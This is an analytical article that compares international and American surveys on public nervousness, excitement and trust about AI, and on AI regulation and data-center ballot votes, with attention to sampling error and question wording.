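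Ipsos considers its samples representative of adults under 75 in 17 mostly rich countries. In 12 others, including Brazil, Indonesia, Thailand and South Africa, the respondents are more urban, more educated or better off than the population, because the survey is online. In India, Ipsos interviewed about 1,800 people face to face and 400 online, all from the higher social classes in urban areas.

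Small changes in a single country mean little. With random samples of 500 people, chance alone can move a country's result by about 6 points from one year to the next.

### The trend since 2022

In Stanford HAI's chart, the share of respondents nervous about AI was 39% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The rise from 2024 to 2025, which the Index staff highlighted in April, only returned nervousness to its 2023 level. The largest increase came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new.

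The countries in the average have also changed over the years. Switzerland, for example, has no figures for 2023. Ipsos publishes results by country for 2023 to 2025, so one can average the same 29 countries in each of those years.

| Average of the same 29 countries | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI products make me nervous | 51.5% | 50.4% | 52.6% |
| AI products make me excited | 54.0% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
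| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 54.4% | 54.8% | 56.3% |

Sampling error on a change in these averages is about 1 point, so the 2-point rise in nervousness since 2024 is probably real, but the 1-point rise since 2023 could be due to chance.

Rounding probably explains why the Index gives the latest rise as 2 points on one page and 3 on another. With Switzerland included, the average rose 2 points, from just under 50.5% to 52.5%. Those averages round to 50% and 53%, which are 3 points apart.

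A separate survey also found a big jump in worry after 2022. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, compared 17 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and late 2024. The share of people at least moderately worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%. This 13-point rise matches the rise in the Ipsos average between 2022 and 2023, and here the list of countries stayed the same.

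### How nervousness and optimism can both rise

The Index reports that the share of respondents who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose by 4 points in 2025, to 59%. The average across the 30 countries that Ipsos lists rose by only 1.6 points, but nervousness also rose that year.

Nervousness and optimism about AI can rise together, because one is a feeling and the other is an overall judgment. The clearest case is India, where the share of people who were nervous rose by 14 points to 65% between 2024 and 2025, while the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 5 points to 67%. At least 32% of Indian respondents must have agreed with both statements.

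The rise in optimism since 2022 is less certain than the rise in nervousness, because the Melbourne survey found that optimism fell. Gillespie and colleagues asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and the average answer across 17 countries fell from 4.4 to 4.1 on a 7-point scale between 2022 and 2024. In Brazil, the share who thought the benefits outweigh the risks fell from 71% to 44%.

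The difference between "drawbacks" and "risks" may matter. Someone who finds ChatGPT useful may see few drawbacks in it today and still worry about what AI could do later. The topics also differed. Ipsos asked about "products and services using artificial intelligence", while some of the Melbourne respondents answered questions about AI in healthcare or in hiring and managing staff.

### Regional differences

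The table groups the countries in the Ipsos survey and gives each group's simple average for 2025.

| Group | Nervous | Excited | More benefits than drawbacks | Expect AI to improve their economy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia, Canada, Great Britain, Ireland, United States | 64% | 37% | 44% | 25% |
| Continental Europe (10 countries) | 49% | 42% | 47% | 27% |
| Latin America (6 countries) | 52% | 57% | 63% | 40% |
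| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | 54% | 76% | 77% | 54% |
| India | 65% | 65% | 67% | 49% |
| Türkiye | 58% | 67% | 66% | 31% |
| South Africa | 47% | 61% | 64% | 45% |
| South Korea | 40% | 69% | 67% | 29% |
| Japan | 29% | 46% | 48% | 21% |

Southeast Asians are about twice as likely to be excited about AI as people in the English-speaking countries. Ipsos's report doesn't include China, but in Stanford HAI's chart, China and Indonesia have the two highest levels of excitement. Fewer than half of respondents in China are nervous.

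Nervousness about AI is high in the five English-speaking countries, where 61% to 67% of people report it. In the ten countries of continental Europe, it is slightly below the average across countries and lower than in Southeast Asia, and the main attitude is a lack of enthusiasm. The usual description of North America and Europe as nervous about AI therefore fits the English-speaking countries but not continental Europe.

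Nervousness and excitement are therefore almost unrelated at the country level. Across the 30 countries, the correlation between them is about −0.1, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that one always falls as the other rises.

Nervousness rose by 14 points in India, the largest rise of any country, and the Indian sample is too big for chance to explain the change. But half of the rise only reversed a fall from 58% to 51% the year before. It would take another high result to show that Indian opinion has really changed, especially since excitement there has stayed between 63% and 66% throughout. Nervousness also rose by 11 points in Hungary and 9 in Chile, and fell by 7 in South Africa.

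### Concern in Pew's 25-country survey

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* is a useful check because respondents weighed concern against excitement in one question. The results look much less optimistic: in the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*).

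The Pew and Ipsos surveys had similar results for the United States and Australia, where about half of adults told Pew they were more concerned than excited. About half of adults in Brazil and Italy also told Pew this, but in the Ipsos survey more people in both countries were excited than nervous (57% against 46% in Brazil, and 49% against 44% in Italy).

In Brazil, the Ipsos sample may be part of the reason. Poushter and colleagues found that people who have less education or use the internet less are more likely to be concerned, and the Ipsos sample has too few of them. This can't explain the result in Italy, where Ipsos considers its sample representative. The question is a more likely cause there, since being nervous about a product that uses AI is different from being concerned about more AI in daily life.

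### The 2026 Ipsos survey

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), subtitled "The Wonder vs. Worry Divide Deepens", covers 32 countries. Its central finding is that excitement and nervousness are now nearly equal worldwide, which is hardly a change from 2025, when excitement was at 52% and nervousness at 53%.

In Ipsos's surveys, the share of people who said AI products had already changed their lives was 52% in 2025 and 54% in 2026. The share who expected AI products to do so in the next three to five years was 67% and then 66%. The two surveys used different lists of countries, so changes this small mean little. They fit Ipsos's conclusion that opinion has moved slowly since 2023.

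People in Asia and Latin America are still more likely to be excited about AI and to see more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos describes people in Europe and North America as more likely to be nervous. This would be new for Europe, where average nervousness in 2025 was slightly below the 30-country average, even with Britain and Ireland included.

In response to a new question in 2026, 62% of workers said AI had saved them time in the past 12 months. The share was 70% among people with high incomes and 54% among those with low incomes. If people judge AI partly by what it does for them, this could make richer people more positive about it, as they are in American surveys on AI in healthcare.

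### Using and trusting AI at work

The Melbourne survey is the largest of these. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The roughly 32,000 people who had jobs also answered questions about AI at work.

The Index's headline figure from this study is that 58% of employees used AI at work on a "semiregular or regular basis", a generous definition that includes people who used it once every few months. Only 31% used it weekly or daily, and 27% never did.

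| Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25 | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees who use AI at work at least every few months | 72% | 49% |
| Employees who trust AI for work | 63% | 45% |
| All adults willing to trust AI | 57% | 39% |
| All adults at least moderately excited about AI | 74% | 51% |
| All adults at least moderately worried about AI | 56% | 64% |

In India, China, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, at least 80% of the employees surveyed used AI at work. These figures don't represent the whole workforce. 87% of respondents in India had a university degree, and 68% of respondents in the United Arab Emirates were men. Gillespie and colleagues controlled for age and education, but this can't correct for the absence of farm workers who never go online.

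This probably explains a contradiction that Stanford HAI points out. In Microsoft's usage data, AI adoption is higher in richer countries, whereas the Melbourne survey found the opposite. Both can be right if relatively few people in poorer countries use AI but educated office workers there use it a great deal.

In this study, trusting AI means being willing to rely on an AI system's output or give it the information it needs. 53% of employees trusted AI for work, ranging from 31% in Japan to 81% in India and Nigeria. Among all adults, 68% in China and 41% in the United States were willing to trust AI. More than 80% of the Chinese respondents also felt optimistic and excited about it, and 43% felt worried. Some people in China may hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes, so the real gap in trust between the two countries could be smaller.

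AI use tends to be higher in countries where people trust it more, but trust has not risen along with use. In the 17 countries with earlier data, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67% between 2022 and 2024, while the share of adults willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. Among employees who had never used AI at work, only 12% gave distrust as a reason, while 58% said it wasn't helpful or necessary for their job.

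### Why countries differ

Hope of economic gain best fits the differences in excitement between countries. Ipsos suggests this explanation, and its country figures support it. Across countries, the share of people excited about AI and the share who expect it to improve their country's economy have a correlation of about 0.84, which is very high for survey results. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people in poorer countries might expect more from AI because it can fill gaps such as a shortage of doctors.

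But someone who is enthusiastic about AI will probably expect it to help the economy too, so the correlation doesn't show which belief comes first. South Korea is also a clear exception. It is rich and its sample is representative. Only 29% of South Koreans expect AI to improve the economy, about the same as in the United States, yet 69% are excited about AI, compared with 38% of Americans.

Economic hopes are barely correlated with nervousness (about 0.1). Trust in government doesn't explain nervousness across countries either, though Ipsos suggested it could account for some of the nervousness in the United States. In countries where more people trust their government to regulate AI, more people are excited about AI (a correlation of about 0.7), but no fewer are nervous. Japanese people trust their government about as little as Americans do, yet they are the least nervous of all.

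Ipsos found that a country's median age didn't explain the pattern, although many of the enthusiastic countries have young populations.

Respondents in some countries may also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and the Ipsos data shows signs of this. In Thailand, 58% agreed that AI products make them nervous and 79% that they make them excited, a total of 137%. In Japan, the two figures added up to only 75%.

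Subtracting the nervous share from the excited share removes most of this effect, because a habit of agreeing raises both. The difference is +22 points for the four Southeast Asian countries, +6 for Latin America, −7 for continental Europe and −27 for the English-speaking countries, so the regional pattern remains. The pattern also appears in the question about the economy, where people choose between "better", "worse" and "the same" rather than agreeing or disagreeing with a statement.

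Answering style matters more for single countries. With the subtraction, Japan scores +17 and moves into the most positive third of the 30 countries, while India drops to zero. Japan's low nervousness may be an effect of the question. When Gillespie and colleagues asked people how worried they felt on a 5-point scale, 70% of Japanese respondents were at least moderately worried, which is above the average for advanced economies. In the Ipsos survey, 29% of Japanese respondents were nervous, the lowest share of any country. The two surveys took place within a few months of each other, so a real change in opinion is unlikely to explain the difference.

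Unrepresentative samples probably make some countries look too optimistic, but they can't explain the biggest gaps. In Indonesia, 80% of respondents were excited about AI. Even if the sample represented only half of the country's adults, and nobody in the other half was excited, the national figure would be 40%, still slightly above the American one. In Brazil, where excitement exceeds nervousness by only 11 points, a more representative sample could easily reverse the result.

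Media coverage might help explain the nervousness that the other theories don't. The five English-speaking countries differ in size, politics and trust in government, yet the shares of people who are nervous are all within 6 points of each other. People in these countries also see many of the same news sites, films and social media posts, including much American debate about AI's dangers. In Singapore, where English is widely used, 58% of people are nervous too, though people there are much more excited. This evidence is only suggestive, because these countries have other things in common, such as a large share of office jobs. A proper test would compare news coverage of AI in each country with changes in opinion there.

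## Trust in governments and companies to control AI

In spring 2025, 31% of Americans told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share among the 30 countries surveyed. The average was 54%, and Singapore had the highest share, at 81%.

The United States ranked last at 31%, just below Japan at 32% and Hungary at 33%. Even with 1,000 respondents in each country, chance could move the difference between two countries by about 4 points, so the order of these three is uncertain. But the 23-point gap between the United States and the average is too large to be due to chance.

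A separate online survey supports the result for Singapore. *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, reports that residents trust their own government, universities and military to oversee AI but have little confidence in the United States or China.

### Trust in the country and trust in its government

Pew Research Center got a higher figure for the United States than Ipsos did. Among 3,605 adults who answered on 24–30 March 2025, 44% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. Ipsos ran its survey from 21 March to 4 April, so a change in opinion can't explain the 13-point difference. The main reason is probably that Ipsos asked about the government and Pew asked about the country.

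Stanford HAI presents the 44% as trust in the government's ability to regulate AI, but the item on Pew's questionnaire was "The United States". A respondent with a low opinion of whoever was in power in Washington could still have expressed trust while thinking of the courts, the states or American engineers.

Pew has also asked its panel about the US government by name, which helps to check this explanation.

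| Survey | Date | Whom people judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | August 2024 | The US government | 62% had little or no confidence |
| Ipsos | March–April 2025 | The US government | 31% trusted it |
| Pew Research Center | March 2025 | The United States | 44% trusted it, 47% did not |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | The US government | 67% had little or no confidence |

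When Pew's question named the government, at most 38% of respondents had more than a little confidence in it in 2024, and at most 33% did in 2026. These upper limits assume that nobody was unsure. Trust could have jumped after the change of president in January 2025 and fallen again within a year, but a difference between the questions is a simpler explanation. Ipsos's 31% therefore looks like a fairly good estimate of trust in the federal government, although it comes from an opt-in panel.

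Pew's answer options may have raised its figure too. Pew counted respondents as trusting if they chose "a lot" or "some" trust, rather than "not too much", "none at all" or "not sure". Only 8% chose "a lot", while 37% chose "some". Someone with only some trust might hesitate to agree with Ipsos's unqualified statement "I trust the government". Pew also asked the same people about China and the EU, and a comparison with China may have made their own country look better.

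The age limit in the Ipsos sample matters less. Ipsos left out Americans aged 75 and older, roughly a tenth of adults. Even if all of them had trusted the government, the Ipsos figure would have been only about 38%.

Twenty-one countries were in both surveys, and Pew's figure was higher in 14 of them. The gap was larger in other English-speaking countries than in the United States: Pew found 64% and Ipsos 40% in Canada, 65% and 46% in Australia, and 57% and 39% in Britain. In Latin America, Ipsos's figures were higher. In Argentina, for example, Pew found 33% and Ipsos 61%.

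With differences this large, a country's rank depends heavily on the survey. In Pew's survey, people in Greece (22%), Argentina, Brazil, Italy and Japan trusted their own country less than Americans did. Stanford HAI's highlighted claim that Americans trust their government least "of any country surveyed" is true only of the Ipsos survey.

### Trust in the EU, the United States and China

Across Pew's 25 countries, a median of 55% of respondents trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*). Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) gives medians of 53% trust and 34% distrust for the EU, 37% and 48% for the United States, and 27% and 60% for China.

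Stanford HAI writes that China "consistently received the lowest ratings across countries", but in Pew's detailed results, more people trusted China than the United States in Mexico (38% against 24%), Indonesia (64% against 54%), Turkey (32% against 23%) and South Africa (57% against 50%).

People's answers also depended heavily on their general opinion of each power. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favorable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavorable view. In Poland, the figures for the EU were 61% and 17%. Many people probably know little about how these governments regulate AI and rely on their overall impression instead. In Japan, 37% were not sure whether they trusted the EU on AI.

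The EU's lead is therefore weak evidence that people around the world prefer European AI rules. It may only show that fewer people dislike the EU. Americans were about as likely to trust the EU (43%) as their own country (44%), while 13% trusted China.

### Whether Americans want more regulation

The AI Index's evidence on American attitudes to regulation comes from the Civic Health and Institutions Project (CHIP50), which several universities run together. The Shorenstein Center's *AI across America* (2025) describes its online survey of nearly 21,000 people as nationally representative. CHIP50 asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Nationally, 41% said not far enough, 27% said too far and 33% were not sure.

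With so many respondents, the national figures have a margin of error of about one point, leaving aside any bias in an online sample. The margin for an average state, with about 420 respondents, is about 5 points, and it is presumably larger for small states. The state rankings could therefore easily change in a new survey. In this one, Missouri and Washington had the highest shares who chose "not far enough", at 48%, and New York and Tennessee had the highest shares who chose "too far", at 31%.

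Stanford HAI also reports that concern about too little regulation outweighs concern about too much in all 50 states. Its chart shows this for 39 states but has no results for the other 11, which all have small populations.

As Northeastern Global News points out, the differences between states don't follow the usual Republican-Democratic divide. Nationally, 45% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans chose "not far enough". Answers varied more by age. Among people 65 and older, 51% chose "not far enough" and 16% "too far", while adults under 30 were almost evenly divided (38% and 35%). Black respondents were also almost evenly divided (32% and 34%).

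Among Americans who gave CHIP50 a definite answer, 60% feared too little regulation, but they were not a majority of all respondents because many were unsure. "Not far enough" would become the majority view if a little over a quarter of the unsure respondents chose it, while "too far" would take the lead only if more than 70% of them did. The unsure respondents are therefore fairly unlikely to reverse the overall lean, but they could change its size.

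The majority is much clearer on whether the government has done enough to regulate AI. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* describes a survey in which 65% said it had done too little, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. These add up to 99%, so almost nobody was unsure or skipped the question. Even among Republicans, 53% said the government had done too little. The survey seems to be the Annenberg Public Policy Center's winter one, since its other results nearly match.

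Judging what the government has done so far is easier than predicting whether future rules will go too far, which may be why so few people were unsure. A person can also think the government has done too little and still worry that it will overreact later, so the two surveys are compatible. Most Americans think regulation so far has been inadequate, and many of them have no settled view on how far it should go.

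Support also weakens when regulation seems to compete with something else people want. In the survey by Ipsos and Google that Stanford HAI describes, 53% of Americans thought advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI was more important, while 44% preferred protecting affected industries through regulation. Requiring companies to disclose their use of AI has far more support, with 79% of people across the 30 countries in favor in Ipsos's 2025 survey.

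Many people in Pew's 2024 survey seemed to want effective AI rules but not to expect them, so low trust in the government doesn't mean opposition to regulation. According to Ipsos (2026), nearly all Americans want the government to play some role in AI, and large shares of both parties want it to protect jobs.

### How the parties changed places

Between August 2024 and February 2026, the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%. The change was much larger within each party.

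| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

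Trust in government on AI depends on who is governing, in the United States and elsewhere. Republicans were more doubtful than Democrats by 16 points in 2024, under a Democratic president, and Democrats were more doubtful by 13 points in 2026, under a Republican one. In these figures, Pew Research Center counts independents who lean toward a party as part of it. Poushter and colleagues found that supporters of the governing party were more trusting in most of the countries they studied.

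Partisanship doesn't fully explain the lack of confidence, though. In the president's party (Democrats in 2024, Republicans in 2026), the share with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 61%. In the other party, it rose from 70% to 74%. Republicans may be more skeptical of regulators whoever is president, which would explain the first increase but not the second.

Overall confidence in companies stayed the same only because Republicans' and Democrats' views moved in opposite directions. Democrats may have come to associate large technology companies with the Trump administration, but Pew's figures can't confirm this.

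Gallup asks a similar question about businesses in general. In May 2026, 27% of Americans trusted them "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier but still somewhat above 2023 and 2024 levels. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Republicans' trust also fell, from 41% to 35%. That drop is compatible with Pew's results if Republicans became more trusting after 2024 and then lost some of that trust.

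In a poll that Courthouse News reported, more than 75% of Americans thought businesses weren't transparent enough about how they used AI.

### Trust in the people who run AI companies

In August 2026, Euronews reported that a majority of 1,088 respondents to a CNBC Generation Lab poll distrusted each of nine prominent AI leaders (Lahiri, 2026, *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*). The article presents this as part of a general public distrust of AI but doesn't mention the respondents' ages. They were US adults aged 18 to 34 (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs*). The results therefore can't represent Americans in general, and young adults trust businesses on AI less than most.

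The pollsters asked people whom they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, with 35% trusting him and 65% not. Alex Karp of the data company Palantir was the least trusted, with 81% not trusting him. Nadella's figures add up to 100%, so the poll apparently had no "don't know" option.

Such an option would have mattered a great deal, because Navigator Research found in October 2026 that 65% of its respondents were unfamiliar with Sam Altman of OpenAI and 83% with Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The table compares the two polls.

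| Leader | Young adults who don't trust him | Navigator: favorable | Navigator: unfavorable | Unfavorable, among those with a view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk | 70% | 36% | 56% | 61% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 71% | 27% | 53% | 66% |
| Sam Altman | 69% | 13% | 22% | 63% |
| Dario Amodei | About 75% | 6% | 12% | 67% |

If young adults are as unfamiliar with Amodei as Navigator's respondents, at least 58 of the 75 points must come from people who don't know who he is. Most of them probably meant that they had no reason to trust a stranger, not that he behaves badly. His figure is therefore no evidence that young people consider him less responsible than Musk or Zuckerberg.

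Among people who have a view, 61% to 67% see each of the four men unfavorably. These majorities are less extreme than the Generation Lab results suggest. Favorability is also broader than trust, and opinions of Musk in particular surely involve much besides AI.

YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), an American poll question from 13 November, refers to "the leaders of major AI companies" as a group, so people who have never heard of Amodei can answer it. Their answers will probably reflect their view of the industry more than of any individual.

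Distrust of the industry extends beyond the United States. Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons say they aren't fans of the big AI companies.

### The votes on data centers

Distrust of the AI industry might also show in how people vote. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on local measures to restrict the construction of data centers, which house the computers that AI systems run on. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 such measures in 10 states. Voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

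The opponents in Capital B's account objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. In the poll reported by Courthouse News, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their community and 24% supported one. Among those opposed, 72% (about 47% of all adults) cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise.

People could make most of the same complaints about a factory as they do about a data center. Whatever they think of AI, they may vote against a data center because of their electric bills, or for one because the town needs the tax revenue. The votes are strong evidence that many communities don't want data centers, but much weaker evidence that distrust of AI companies changes how people vote.

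Distrust could still play a part, because voters must decide whether to believe developers' promises. Lahiri reports that data centers face opposition even where developers offer job guarantees. In the Courthouse News poll, 77% of supporters cited job creation, so part of the disagreement may be over whether the jobs will come. Lahiri also suggests that many people see no clear personal benefit from data centers, which would give them a reason to vote no even if they trusted the developer.

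The places that voted weren't a random sample of the country either, because opponents are more likely to get a measure onto the ballot where they are numerous and organized. A better test of the role of distrust would compare these votes with votes on warehouses or power plants that put similar demands on a town.

### People who distrust the companies but use their products

People's own use of AI suggests the opposite. In Navigator's October poll, 56% used AI at least weekly, up 7 points since December 2025. In the University of Melbourne's survey, few of the employees who had never used AI at work gave distrust as the reason. One could conclude that people don't mean it when they tell pollsters they distrust AI companies.

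Pew found that about two-thirds of Americans under 30 use chatbots, while only 20% in that age group told Gallup they had at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. If the samples are comparable, at least 47% of young adults use chatbots without that trust.

Using a product requires much less trust than relying on its maker to act responsibly without supervision. A driver can buy gasoline every week and still think oil companies need strict environmental rules. A chatbot user only has to believe the answer will be useful. The survey questions cover more than that, including harm to other people.

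Users who distrust one AI company also have few alternatives. According to Pew Research Center, the six chatbots that Americans use most are ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. Altman, Sundar Pichai, Nadella, Zuckerberg, Musk and Amodei lead the companies that make them, and most of the young adults in the Generation Lab poll distrusted all six men. People who share that view often have to choose between using a chatbot from a company they distrust and using none.

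Continued use of AI shows that many people's distrust isn't strong enough to make them give up something helpful. But continued use is a poor predictor of how they will vote, because they can vote for stricter rules and keep using AI.

Neither party has yet gained much from this distrust. Navigator found that 52% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and 33% approved. But when asked which side they trusted on the issue, only 32% chose Democrats, while 23% chose Trump and the Republicans. Another 44% trusted neither or weren't sure, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration.
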